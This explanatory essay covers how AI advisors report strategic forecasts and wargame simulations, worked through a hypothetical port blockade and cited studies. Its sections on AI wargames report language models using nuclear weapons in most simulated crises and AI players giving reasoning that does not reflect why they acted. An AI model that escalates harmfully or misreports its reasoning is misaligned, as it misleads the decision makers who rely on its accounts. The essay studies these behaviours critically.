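# How AI advisors should report strategic forecasts and simulation results to decision makers

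## What an AI advisor reports, and the two ways a leader can be misled

A strategic forecast describes how a contested, largely unrepeatable situation may develop, to inform a leader's choice. It might address whether a neighbour will attack or whether a rival company will cut its prices. Analysts, statisticians and wargamers have made such forecasts for decades. AI systems now make them too, chiefly large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text and can weigh evidence, state a probability or play the part of a government in a simulated crisis. Leaders seldom see the raw output. They usually read a report of it, and mistakes can arise both in writing the report and in reading it.

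A hypothetical government, whose trade passes through one main port, wants to know whether a neighbouring state will blockade that port within 180 days. Its AI advisor simulates a crisis 1,000 times, with language models playing the participants, and the neighbour imposes a blockade in 620 of the runs. Preparing for a blockade would cost 30 million and would avert a loss of 200 million if one came. A minister must decide whether to spend the money.

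The figure of 620 in 1,000 is a count of what language models did in a made-up crisis, and it is not yet a probability about the real port. An advisor may still be tempted to report that "there is a 62 per cent chance of a blockade", because the sentence is short, it answers the question, and the division is correct.

This set-up is realistic. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner's essay, attributes the change to scale. Games with human players are so expensive that a team normally gets one or two runs. AI now allows thousands, with different starting conditions, opposing moves and dice rolls. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a game much like the port case, in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute.

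### Five kinds of output

The minister could receive any of five quite different products in answer to the same question. In a short summary they can look alike.

| Output | How it comes about | What the minister might read |
|---|---|---|
| Judgmental forecast | A person or a language model weighs the evidence and states a probability | An analyst's own estimate, after reading the neighbour's naval orders and speeches |
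| Statistical forecast | A formula that fits past cases turns present measurements into a probability | "Disputes with these features led to a blockade this often" |
| Simulation | A model plays the situation forward under set rules, usually many times | "The neighbour blockaded the port in 620 of 1,000 runs" |
| Scenario | A writer, human or AI, sets out one coherent future, with or without a probability | "The neighbour starts with safety inspections, and within a week insurers withdraw cover" |
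| Wargame | Players, human or AI, make decisions in a structured conflict and live with the results | "When our team escorted tankers, the other team laid mines" |

AI has advanced most visibly in judgmental forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which ask whether something will happen, and that general-purpose models trail the specialised systems by only about six months. A government that wanted forecasts of that quality used to have to hire a team of top human forecasters, spend thousands of dollars and wait weeks. Alexander treats AI's skill at conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another, as still unsettled. The minister needs answers to both kinds, such as "Will the neighbour blockade the port?" and "If we prepare openly, does a blockade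 become less likely?"

Statistical forecasts need past cases, and there are few for strategic events, especially port blockades, which are rarer than most. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, lists scarce and inconsistent data among the main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI, because such events are relatively rare and their triggers can be random.

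Scenarios often have no probabilities attached, and their writers may not intend any. For example, in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a foresight team in the UK Cabinet Office describes three futures for government analysts and warns that reality will probably blend elements of all three. Anyone who gave each future a percentage, as if exactly one of them would occur, would have misread them.

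NATO's wargaming handbook defines a wargame by three elements: players make decisions, the game's mechanics introduce friction, and players get feedback on the results of their decisions. The definition does not include a probability. The think tank CSIS ran 26 games for *Lights Out?*, its study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Every game started with a blockade, so no tally of the 26 could show how likely one is. The games could show what a blockade might lead to, and CSIS concluded that it would create pressures to escalate that are hard to contain.

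The port case belongs in two rows of the table, because each run is a small wargame with AI players and the 1,000 runs together make a simulation. The one-line report makes the result look as if it belongs in a different row, as if the advisor had weighed the evidence about the actual neighbour and arrived at 62 per cent.

### Likelihood, confidence, calibration and base rate

A humbler question about the same port brings out four terms that people often run together. Will the dockworkers strike this summer?

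Suppose that 10 of the port's last 40 pay disputes ended in a strike. The *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases, is then 25 per cent. An analyst who learns that the union has already balloted its members may put the *likelihood* of a strike, the probability that it will happen, at 40 per cent. A second analyst, who has read only one newspaper story, may also write 40 per cent. The first analyst's estimate deserves more *confidence*. Confidence is how well founded an estimate is, judging by the evidence and the agreement behind it.

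*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster has called fifty events 20 per cent likely, about ten should have happened. Judging calibration requires a record of many forecasts, because a single strike or blockade cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

The count of 620 supplies none of these four things. It doesn't include the history of real blockades, an assessment of the evidence, or the advisor's record on past forecasts. It most resembles the likelihood, but that also has to come from another source. A minister who reads "62 per cent" may well assume that someone has worked out all four.

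### False precision lies in the report, over-reliance in the reader

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the method behind it can support. The 62 per cent line is a clear example, because it presents an exact count from the model as an equally exact claim about the world.

A vendor's sales claims can mislead a leader more crudely. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an October 2026 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined Rhombus Power, a company that sold AI forecasts to the US military. Its chief executive claimed that the platform had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". A letter to Ukraine's defence minister called the forecast "accurate within 12 hours". That precision would be astonishing, since the invasion's planners could still change the date,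 and a buyer would also need to know about the platform's misses and false alarms. Drawing on former employees, officials, emails and military assessments, POGO found that the firm often failed to deliver what it advertised. A former vice president also accuses the company in a lawsuit of mishandling classified information to inflate its products' capabilities. A company spokesperson said that an outside law firm had found no evidence to corroborate the allegations.

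Some readers doubted the results despite their excessive precision. Staff from at least one command believed that the company was using its friendships with senior leaders to hide product failures.

Over-reliance is a different fault. It means following AI advice when the advice is wrong, and it can happen without any spurious digits. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the US military in spring 2026 during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They stood down after officials determined that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to the agency story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).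 The account depends on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the sources are right, the problem was an unqualified, false statement about the cargo. Checking the identification exposed the error, which rounding a number would not have done.

Who over-relied on the chatbot also matters, because the analyst read its output directly and everyone who began planning the boarding got it secondhand. Such output may pass through three or four people before it reaches a minister.

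In the port case, either fault can just as easily occur without the other. One minister gets the falsely precise 62 per cent line, asks where it came from, hears that language models played the crisis, and sets the figure aside until someone can explain it. Another minister gets a properly vague report that a blockade is "likely". The judgement happens to be mistaken, but the minister over-relies on it, ordering the preparations without asking any questions.

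### Rejecting good advice is an error too

Teaching leaders to distrust everything an AI system produces would be a poor remedy. Under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right, can do as much harm as over-reliance, or more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own incorrect judgement.

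Researchers call over-reliance *automation bias* and under-reliance *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues split automation bias into two forms, and both could happen at the port. Spending the 30 million because of a mistaken warning would be an error of commission. Doing nothing because the system raised no alarm would be an error of omission. Errors of omission are easy to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards.

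Kahn and colleagues suggest two reasons why under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance. AI errors at present tend to be plausible falsehoods, which makes excessive trust the more obvious worry. People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. For the port, however, under-reliance costs more. Needless preparations waste 30 million, while a minister who dismisses a sound warning suffers a loss of 200 million that spending 30 million would have averted.

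The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, but that people without automation bias are not necessarily averse to algorithms. A reader can therefore be free of both, so appropriate reliance is not a halfway point between trust and suspicion. Burying every finding in caveats does not help such a reader tell sound advice from unsound.

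### Where such advice already reaches senior staff

The best-documented case is a two-week US Air Force wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, including Pacific Air Forces leaders and allied planners. They used WarMatrix, a system that combines existing models and data with AI to speed up analysis, while people remained in charge of planning and decided the results of moves. The Air Force's announcement, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), reports that the game produced insights for the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff. It calls such insights "timely" and "credible", but gives no examples and doesn't indicate how sure the staff were.

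AI had a supporting part in that game, and the Air Force wants it to have a larger one. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's Studies and Analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that it plans to use AI for both its own side and the adversary's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes Niewood on building "personas of commanders and operators" to capture the fog of war. It describes an earlier request to industry for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other, which would give the Air Force something very like the port simulation.

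A US Indo-Pacific Command official told the trade publication Defense One in May 2025 that the command was already using a large language model to assess courses of action, the alternative plans that staff put before a commander. *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes the occasion, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The exercise helps the command's components get certified as ready for combat.

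*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model for "simulating battle scenarios", among other tasks, during the strikes on Iran. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is one part of the larger Maven Smart System, which combines data and software for finding targets, rather than a chatbot advising a commander directly. The public doesn't know what the simulations looked like or who read the results.

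Civilian governments are moving toward AI advisors too. Ynetnews' *Inside Israel's AI system built to predict the future* describes four systems that a team in Israel's science ministry runs to support other ministries' long-term planning. In one of the Cabinet Office's three future scenarios, ministers put their questions directly to an AI system. Without an analyst to interpret the output for them, the system itself would have to report it well.

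Two findings suggest that it should not start from a presumption of trust. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, and in one phase AI played a complete game alone. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the play had strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures. A leader who saw only the story of that game would have had little reason to suspect these failures. Results improved significantly in a later phase, when people rejoined the game and the rules were in a more structured format.

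Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that rank courses of action for commanders, on the assumption that a human still decides. They think this assumption is flawed, since these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The port minister, too, chooses between preparing and not preparing because those are the options in the report.

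### The order of the work

Turning 620 runs into advice that the minister can use takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before. The advisor first has to settle what kind of claim the runs can support, and then how far the model could be wrong about the real neighbour. Next, the advisor has to consider its record on earlier forecasts, which may be a reason to move the estimate. It can then judge how much confidence the estimate deserves, and after that decide which words and digits to use. The wording has to suit a reader, so the advisor also needs to know how people respond to AI advice. Finally, the briefing has to connect the forecast to the minister's decision on whether to spend the 30 million.

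## Decide what the simulation or wargame can show

The advisor has to decide which of three claims is supported by a result of 620 blockades in 1,000 simulated crises. The claims are that a blockade is possible, that it tends to follow under certain assumptions, and that it has a certain probability in the real world. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

A *possibility claim* states that events could take a certain path. A single run can suggest one, such as "The neighbour could close the port without firing a shot, by ordering safety inspections that lead insurers to withdraw cover." Before writing that sentence, the advisor needs people who know the neighbour's navy and the insurance market to check every step, because a language model can invent a patrol ship or a legal power. If the steps are sound, it doesn't matter that a model generated them.

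A *conditional claim* states what tends to follow under given assumptions, such as "With this model, these rules and this opening crisis, the neighbour blockaded the port in 620 of 1,000 runs." To make one, the advisor needs many runs, a full list of the assumptions and a second batch of runs that gives a similar count. The second batch checks that the result is stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Conditional claims are more useful when the advisor compares two batches that differ in one respect. For example, if the simulated neighbour backs down more often when the government prepares openly than when it prepares in secret, the minister learns what effect openness has, at least in the model.

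A *probability claim* is about the world: "The neighbour has an X per cent chance of blockading the port within 180 days." The advisor cannot get X from the runs alone and also needs evidence that ties the model to real events, such as how comparable disputes ended or how often earlier forecasts made in the same way came true. If the simulation had proved well calibrated on many past disputes, the advisor could treat the count as a probability, but port blockades are too rare for anyone to have such a record.

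"There is a 62 per cent chance of a blockade" is therefore a probability claim, but the evidence behind it supports only a conditional one. Always falling back on the possibility claim would be safe but uninformative. Almost anything is possible, so a minister who hears only that a blockade could happen learns very little from 1,000 runs.

### What wargamers want from a game

Most professional wargamers would not use a game to estimate the probability of an outcome. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, holds that games do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues strongly for using more AI in games, but it also says that "Games cannot predict the future" and that most analysts can't either.

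Although gamers widely accept that games are not predictive, Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* points out that most games look to the future in some way, so the predictive value of what people learn from them is critical. A game with no bearing on the next 180 days can't help the port minister decide whether to spend 30 million. But a game can bear on the future without producing a probability, and wargamers have fairly definite ideas about how.

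Wargames mainly draw out human judgment. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes them as a way to put people into complex situations for which little real-world data exists. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that an interview might never reveal. When a game runs only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players made their decisions, so the debrief is very important. An analyst might learn there which intelligence a player ignored, or whether working in a team made people more aggressive. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) reports that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project whose ending may mean less than the play that led to it.

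Games also reveal moves that nobody had considered. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. When Norway tried to board it, the AI responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude exports and staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. This response split the allied players, with some wanting to press on and others fearing they would lose the public argument. A leader can use that finding without knowing how likely the scenario is, because it identifies a disagreement that allies could settle before a crisis.

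In the port case, a comparable finding might be that the trade ministry wants naval escorts for merchant ships while the foreign ministry thinks escorts would give the neighbour a pretext. A simulation played entirely by language models would not reveal this disagreement, because nobody from either ministry would be taking part.

The field has reporting norms to match. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, collects several from wargaming handbooks and research:

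- A British defence handbook asks for a statement of confidence with each ruling on a move, together with the reason for the ruling.
- Work on "wargame pathologies" from the research organisation CNA asks umpires to record their major assumptions, because umpires who lose track of them let events break the game's own rules.
- Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a professional working group on the validity of wargames, argues that games go wrong when they treat the players' decisions as the main output. The reasoning behind the decisions is worth more.

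Wargame reports have often fallen short of this. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* observed in 2017 that they still seldom stated how confident their writers were. CSIS complains that a typical report describes the scenario, the roles and each turn, but gives so little detail on method that nobody could repeat the game. Such gaps are harder to excuse in an AI simulation, because the computer can save every instruction, move and ruling. The port advisor should be able to hand over all of these records.

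### Why a count of games is not a probability

The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* complains that many senior leaders expect a wargame to act as an "electronic oracle". Running a simulation many times encourages that expectation, because an outcome that occurs in 620 out of 1,000 runs looks like a poll result.

The formula for sampling error in a poll also applies to repeated runs of a simulation. If a share *p* of *n* runs ends in a blockade, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.62 and *n* at 1,000, it is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 59 to 65 per cent. With 100,000 runs, the range would shrink to about 0.3 points either side of the result. But the range applies only to the share of blockades that this model would produce, under these rules, if it ran for ever. Unlike a pollster, who samples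 the voters whose opinions matter, the advisor has sampled only the model and not the neighbour.

Every copy of a language model has the same biases, so more runs cannot expose them. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a very precise wrong answer. Human players have biases too, but these vary from person to person, so averaging over many groups removes some of the error.

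The opening of the game causes a second problem. Every one of the 1,000 runs began with a crisis already under way, whereas the minister asked about the next 180 days, in which there may be no crisis. The two questions are related as follows:

P(blockade) = P(crisis) × P(blockade, given a crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(blockade, given no crisis)

Suppose that a crisis has an even chance of starting within the 180 days, and that the neighbour would never impose a blockade without one. Then even a flawless simulation would imply a 31 per cent chance of a blockade, half the figure in the one-line report. Game designers pick openings because they are interesting or alarming, and seldom because they are common. CSIS describes research teams choosing the worst terrain and the scariest opposing forces, until every scenario leads to war.

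In any game with free choices, a referee has to rule on whether each move succeeds. Downes-Martin calls the referee the dominant player because the rulings determine the situation everyone else faces. Epstein measured how consistent AI referees are, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. The dice rolls stayed fixed, so only the ruling could change a result. Rerunning the same referee changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it started from a rulebook figure it could adjust, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the odds freely.

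A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings. Epstein's test cannot show which rulings were right, and the games were not professional wargames. Still, the test gives the port advisor a good reason to rerun the referee as well as the players, because a ruling on whether an early convoy gets past the inspection line could decide how a run ends.

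### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Many readers got their first idea of how AI behaves in a crisis from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

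Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, appeared in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent of games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases a random accident built into the simulation had escalated a less severe choice to that level. No model picked any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side.

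The game's rules help to explain these numbers. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which could only make the action more escalatory. Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of those without one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines' effect is hard to isolate because they were tied to particular scenarios, and that 21 games, each of which accounts for almost five percentage points, are too few for firm statistics.

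So the 95 per cent figure supports the conditional claim that, under these rules, these three models nearly always used nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling, meaning threats and shows of force. The paper itself gives 95 per cent for games in which both sides signalled, but also for games in which a model used the weapons, so someone who read only the headline would miss the more alarming result.

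Other games have produced very different counts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five earlier models, which all escalated in some way but rarely used nuclear weapons. In League and Dawson's border dispute, the AI players avoided war in two versions of the game and turned to nuclear weapons in a third, in which one side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. In Wolfe's Arctic game, ChatGPT played Russia under instructions that included a penalty for escalating, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. These counts can't be read as probabilities, because they would put the chance of nuclear use in a crisis anywhere from zero to nearly certain.

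### Evidence about models or about leaders

Panda and Reddie's main objection to such studies is that games between language models produce data about language models, while humans still make the decisions in real crises. Better rules would not resolve this objection. They consider it a category error to call these exercises wargames, because doing so treats a method for studying how people think under pressure as a search for the best move. They don't object to Payne's work as a study of "machine psychology", and think it could help developers improve their models.

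Panda and Reddie also offer a reason why the models escalate. The classic texts of nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept a defeat. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them, and officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on published text therefore gets a one-sided picture. Panda and Reddie present this as plausible rather than proven, and League and Dawson's runs suggest another explanation, the game's objectives. The same reasoning about published text applies to the port. The neighbour's threats to close the strait would be widely available online, but its admirals' worries about the consequences would not, so the simulated neighbour may well be more resolute than the real one.

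The best-known test of how closely models resemble human players is now old. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. (The conference version has 107 experts.) In the crisis, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Players advise the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon, then plan what to do next after it misfires and causes casualties.

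Overall, the models' answers resembled the experts', but the match was less consistent for individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 only 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. When a model wrote out the discussion within a team, the simulated teammates maintained what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did, which gives reason to doubt that a model can simulate a particular leader from a description in a prompt.

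All three models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not closed the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students who had played four crisis simulations at American universities. In the opening round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choice would produce with the three to six options each decision offered. The students were not experts. Each model's choice was also compared with that of only one student group, so the study cannot show how often two groups of people would have agreed. The drop between rounds is still a reason to doubt the port simulation, in which a blockade comes several moves into the crisis.

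The models in that study justified their choices by appealing to cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning, whereas Payne's models were ruthless nuclear strategists. Wolfe's reviewers also found the AI too calm. Experts on Russia found its play logical and measured, but said it lacked the personal threats and sudden, disproportionate moves they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to a prompt that described Russia's institutions in detail but hardly described its leader. The models evidently have no single bias that an advisor could subtract from the count.

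AI players' explanations need similar care, because they may not be reliable accounts of why the players acted. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) studied why the models acted as well as what they did, and the models produced hundreds of thousands of words of reasoning. League and Dawson list falsely reported reasoning among the known faults of AI players. In Wolfe's game, the stated rationales tended to describe what a move achieved rather than why the AI had preferred it to the alternatives. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and still chose restraint, which a human player would be asked to explain in a debrief.

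### The case for repeated games and AI players

Some of this criticism applies to human games too. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. They also point out that most wargames described as analytic have small samples and no proper control group. Players' moods and backgrounds vary, and games push people to act when real governments might wait. With AI players, an analyst can at least fix a player's background and change one condition at a time.

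CSIS wants to use the low cost of AI games to vary how they begin. Instead of paying for one large game with a single path to war, a team could write several openings and see which lessons hold in all of them. For the port, the advisor might start some runs with a fishing dispute and others with an election in the neighbouring state. This would greatly strengthen the conditional claim, but it would not show how often such disputes or elections lead to trouble in reality.

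League and Dawson argue that strategists increasingly have to predict machine behaviour too. If leaders consult AI systems before they act, a wargame should study "decision-maker cognition" rather than human cognition alone. That seems right, and it narrows Panda and Reddie's objection without removing it. If the neighbour's staff rely on a language model for advice, a simulation with the same model would provide some evidence of the advice they are likely to receive, but not of whether their president would follow it.

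Turning a count into a probability requires calibration against something outside the model, and League and Dawson admit that this is the hard part. They suggest comparing AI play with mathematically optimal strategies, human play and historical cases. Historical cases are a tricky test because they appear in the models' training data, so a model could score very well by reproducing the known outcomes. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

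Greater skill might make up for this, and the case that models are nearing expert strategic ability has become stronger. Payne compares the reasoning of the tournament's best player to graduate-level analysis, and AI forecasters already match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. A language-model agent in *WGSR-Bench* did much worse, winning between 5 and 65 per cent of its games depending on the scenario, but that benchmark dates from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

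If a model can play wargames skilfully, that mainly helps an advisor make claims about what is possible, because a stronger player will find more routes to a blockade and fewer silly ones. It helps less with claims about what is probable, because the minister wants to know what one particular government will do, and that government may be stubborn, badly informed or divided. Cohen points out that even well-informed officials forget things, so a model that draws on far more information than they do is a worse stand-in for them. Cohen also doubts that language models will ever play such games the way professionals do. That prediction is risky given the current rate of progress, but even if it is wrong, a model can become more expert and less like the leader it represents.

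If the model is a good forecaster, the advisor can use that skill more directly by giving it all the evidence and asking how likely a blockade is, instead of having it act out the crisis and counting how often a blockade results. The answer would be a judgmental forecast, which the advisor could judge by the model's record on other questions.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, would go much further and keep every wargame that uses language models away from policy until it has an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument, open to inspection, that relying on the wargame is safe. One reason is that when models both play and referee, their text determines both what an actor attempts and what happens next, so the rulings can introduce escalation. The ban looks too strict for claims that something is possible. A naval officer can check, without trusting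 the model, whether the neighbour has enough ships to run inspections. Requiring a safety case is more reasonable for the count of 620, because nobody can check it without examining the whole simulation.

### When a detailed story starts to seem likely

The advisor may find a number too dry and describe one of the 620 runs instead. In that run, the neighbour announces safety inspections on Monday after a collision at sea. By Thursday two tankers are waiting outside the port, and the following week the insurers withdraw. The minister can picture these events, so a blockade may seem more likely than before, although the story has added no evidence.

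Each detail added to a story makes that exact story less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because each step explains the next. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. On average, the estimates for the longer story were more than three times as high, even though it could not be more likely than the shorter one.

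Those analysts were reacting to a single sentence, whereas language models can produce pages of consistent detail for every run, including invented cables and news footage. CSIS welcomes cheap AI-generated images as a way to enrich games, and Panda and Reddie hope that AI will help human players to "live" a scenario. Immersion is the purpose of the exercise for players, because it makes them decide as they might under real pressure. A minister who reads the story afterwards is immersed in it without having made any of the decisions. The AI-only game at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre also showed that polish is not a sign of quality.

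A blockade is more likely than any single five-step story that leads to it, because the neighbour could reach a blockade by many routes and their chances add up. The story about inspections might describe only a handful of the 620 runs. A sceptical minister might overlook this and dismiss the blockade because the story is improbable.

The advisor can guard against both errors by stating how many runs followed the same route and describing one of the 380 runs without a blockade in equal detail. Explaining why the report includes this story also helps. If it is there because nobody in the ministry had thought of safety inspections, the minister has a good reason to ask the port authority about them, but no reason to think a blockade is more likely.

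## Work out how far the model could be wrong

If specialists have checked the port simulation for absurdities, and a second batch of 1,000 runs gives almost the same number of blockades as the first, the advisor can soundly claim that the neighbour tends to impose a blockade in this model, under these rules. Three sources of error could still make that number a poor guide to what the real neighbour would do.

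- *Chance variation between runs* arises because language models choose their words partly at random and dice settle some of the moves. More runs shrink it.
- *Uncertain inputs* are facts that the simulation needs but nobody knows for sure, such as whether a foreign navy would escort merchant ships. The advisor can try several values, and better intelligence may narrow them.
- *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and rules. The simulation may treat a quarrelling government as a single player, or leave out the insurers. Knowing every input exactly would not cure that.

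### What happens when the assumptions change

Chance variation is the easiest error to estimate, and the formula for sampling error has already given a range of 59 to 65 per cent. A report of "62 per cent (59 to 65)" would look careful because it includes a margin of error.

The advisor now picks four assumptions that the ministry's experts dispute. For each one, it chooses a plausible alternative and reruns the simulation 1,000 times with only that assumption changed.

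| Assumption | Original setting | Alternative | Runs ending in blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign navies | Stay away | Escort merchant ships | 33% |
| Language model playing the neighbour | The advisor's usual model | One from another developer | 43% |
| Opening event | Collision at sea | Port police arrest a crew from the neighbour | 70% |
| The neighbour's instructions | Protect national interests | Also settle the dispute this year | 75% |

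Four assumptions with two settings each make sixteen combinations. When the advisor runs them all, the share of blockades ranges from 18 per cent, with escorts and the other developer's model, to 81 per cent, with the arrest and the added goal. That range is 63 points wide, while the formula's interval of "59 to 65" is 6 points wide. The interval is calculated correctly, but it is falsely precise because it measures only the smallest of the errors.

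The advisor can also use the test to decide what to investigate next. Escorts matter more than anything else in the table, and the ministry can ask its allies whether they would send any. Escorts and the opening event are clearly inputs, while the choice of language model is structural. The neighbour's instructions are harder to classify, because anyone can change a sentence in a prompt, but doing so also alters how the simulated government reasons.

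The figures 18 and 81 per cent are the extremes of sixteen combinations that one advisor thought of, so they are not a better confidence interval. A fifth assumption could push them further apart. Averaging the sixteen shares doesn't help, because the average depends on which assumptions the advisor thought to vary as well as on the neighbour. The sixteen shares average about 50 per cent, but an advisor who had never thought of escorts would have run only eight of the combinations and got an average of about 63 per cent.

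### Why a spread of model results is not a probability

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world in which modellers test simulations against other simulations and know every flaw in them perfectly. Simulated frequencies are probabilities in that world. They argue that anyone who treats those frequencies as real-world probabilities is making an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect, usually without noticing.

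Thompson and Smith start from the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in a model's starting conditions grows into a large error in its forecast. Modellers deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points, and the spread of results represents the uncertainty if the model's equations are right. But if the equations are slightly wrong, the spread can be too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place, however good the starting conditions were. Thompson and Smith call this the Hawkmoth Effect.

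They also see no obvious way to repair it with more statistics. If an input is unknown, such as how many patrol ships are fit for sea, an analyst can spread probability over its possible values. But if the model's structure is unknown, the analyst would have to spread probability over all the models that somebody might have built instead, and it is unclear how to do that. For the same reason, pooling the results of several imperfect models may not give a distribution that resembles the real one.

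Some philosophers of science, including Eric Winsberg, dispute how much the mathematics behind the Hawkmoth Effect proves about ordinary models. Thompson and Smith accept that an imperfect model may forecast usefully for quite a long time. The port advisor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the crisis game is written in prose rather than equations. Changing the language model moved the result by 19 points, which is enough evidence that structure matters here.

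A model's results also leave out any event that the model cannot produce. Thompson and Smith call these events Big Surprises and say they happen disturbingly often. If the neighbour's government cannot fall in the simulation, it will survive all 16,000 runs, and the advisor will have given a coup a probability of zero without ever considering one. Adding the missing parts, such as coups, insurers or a finance ministry, can make the model less accurate, Thompson and Smith caution, because each addition interacts with everything already there.

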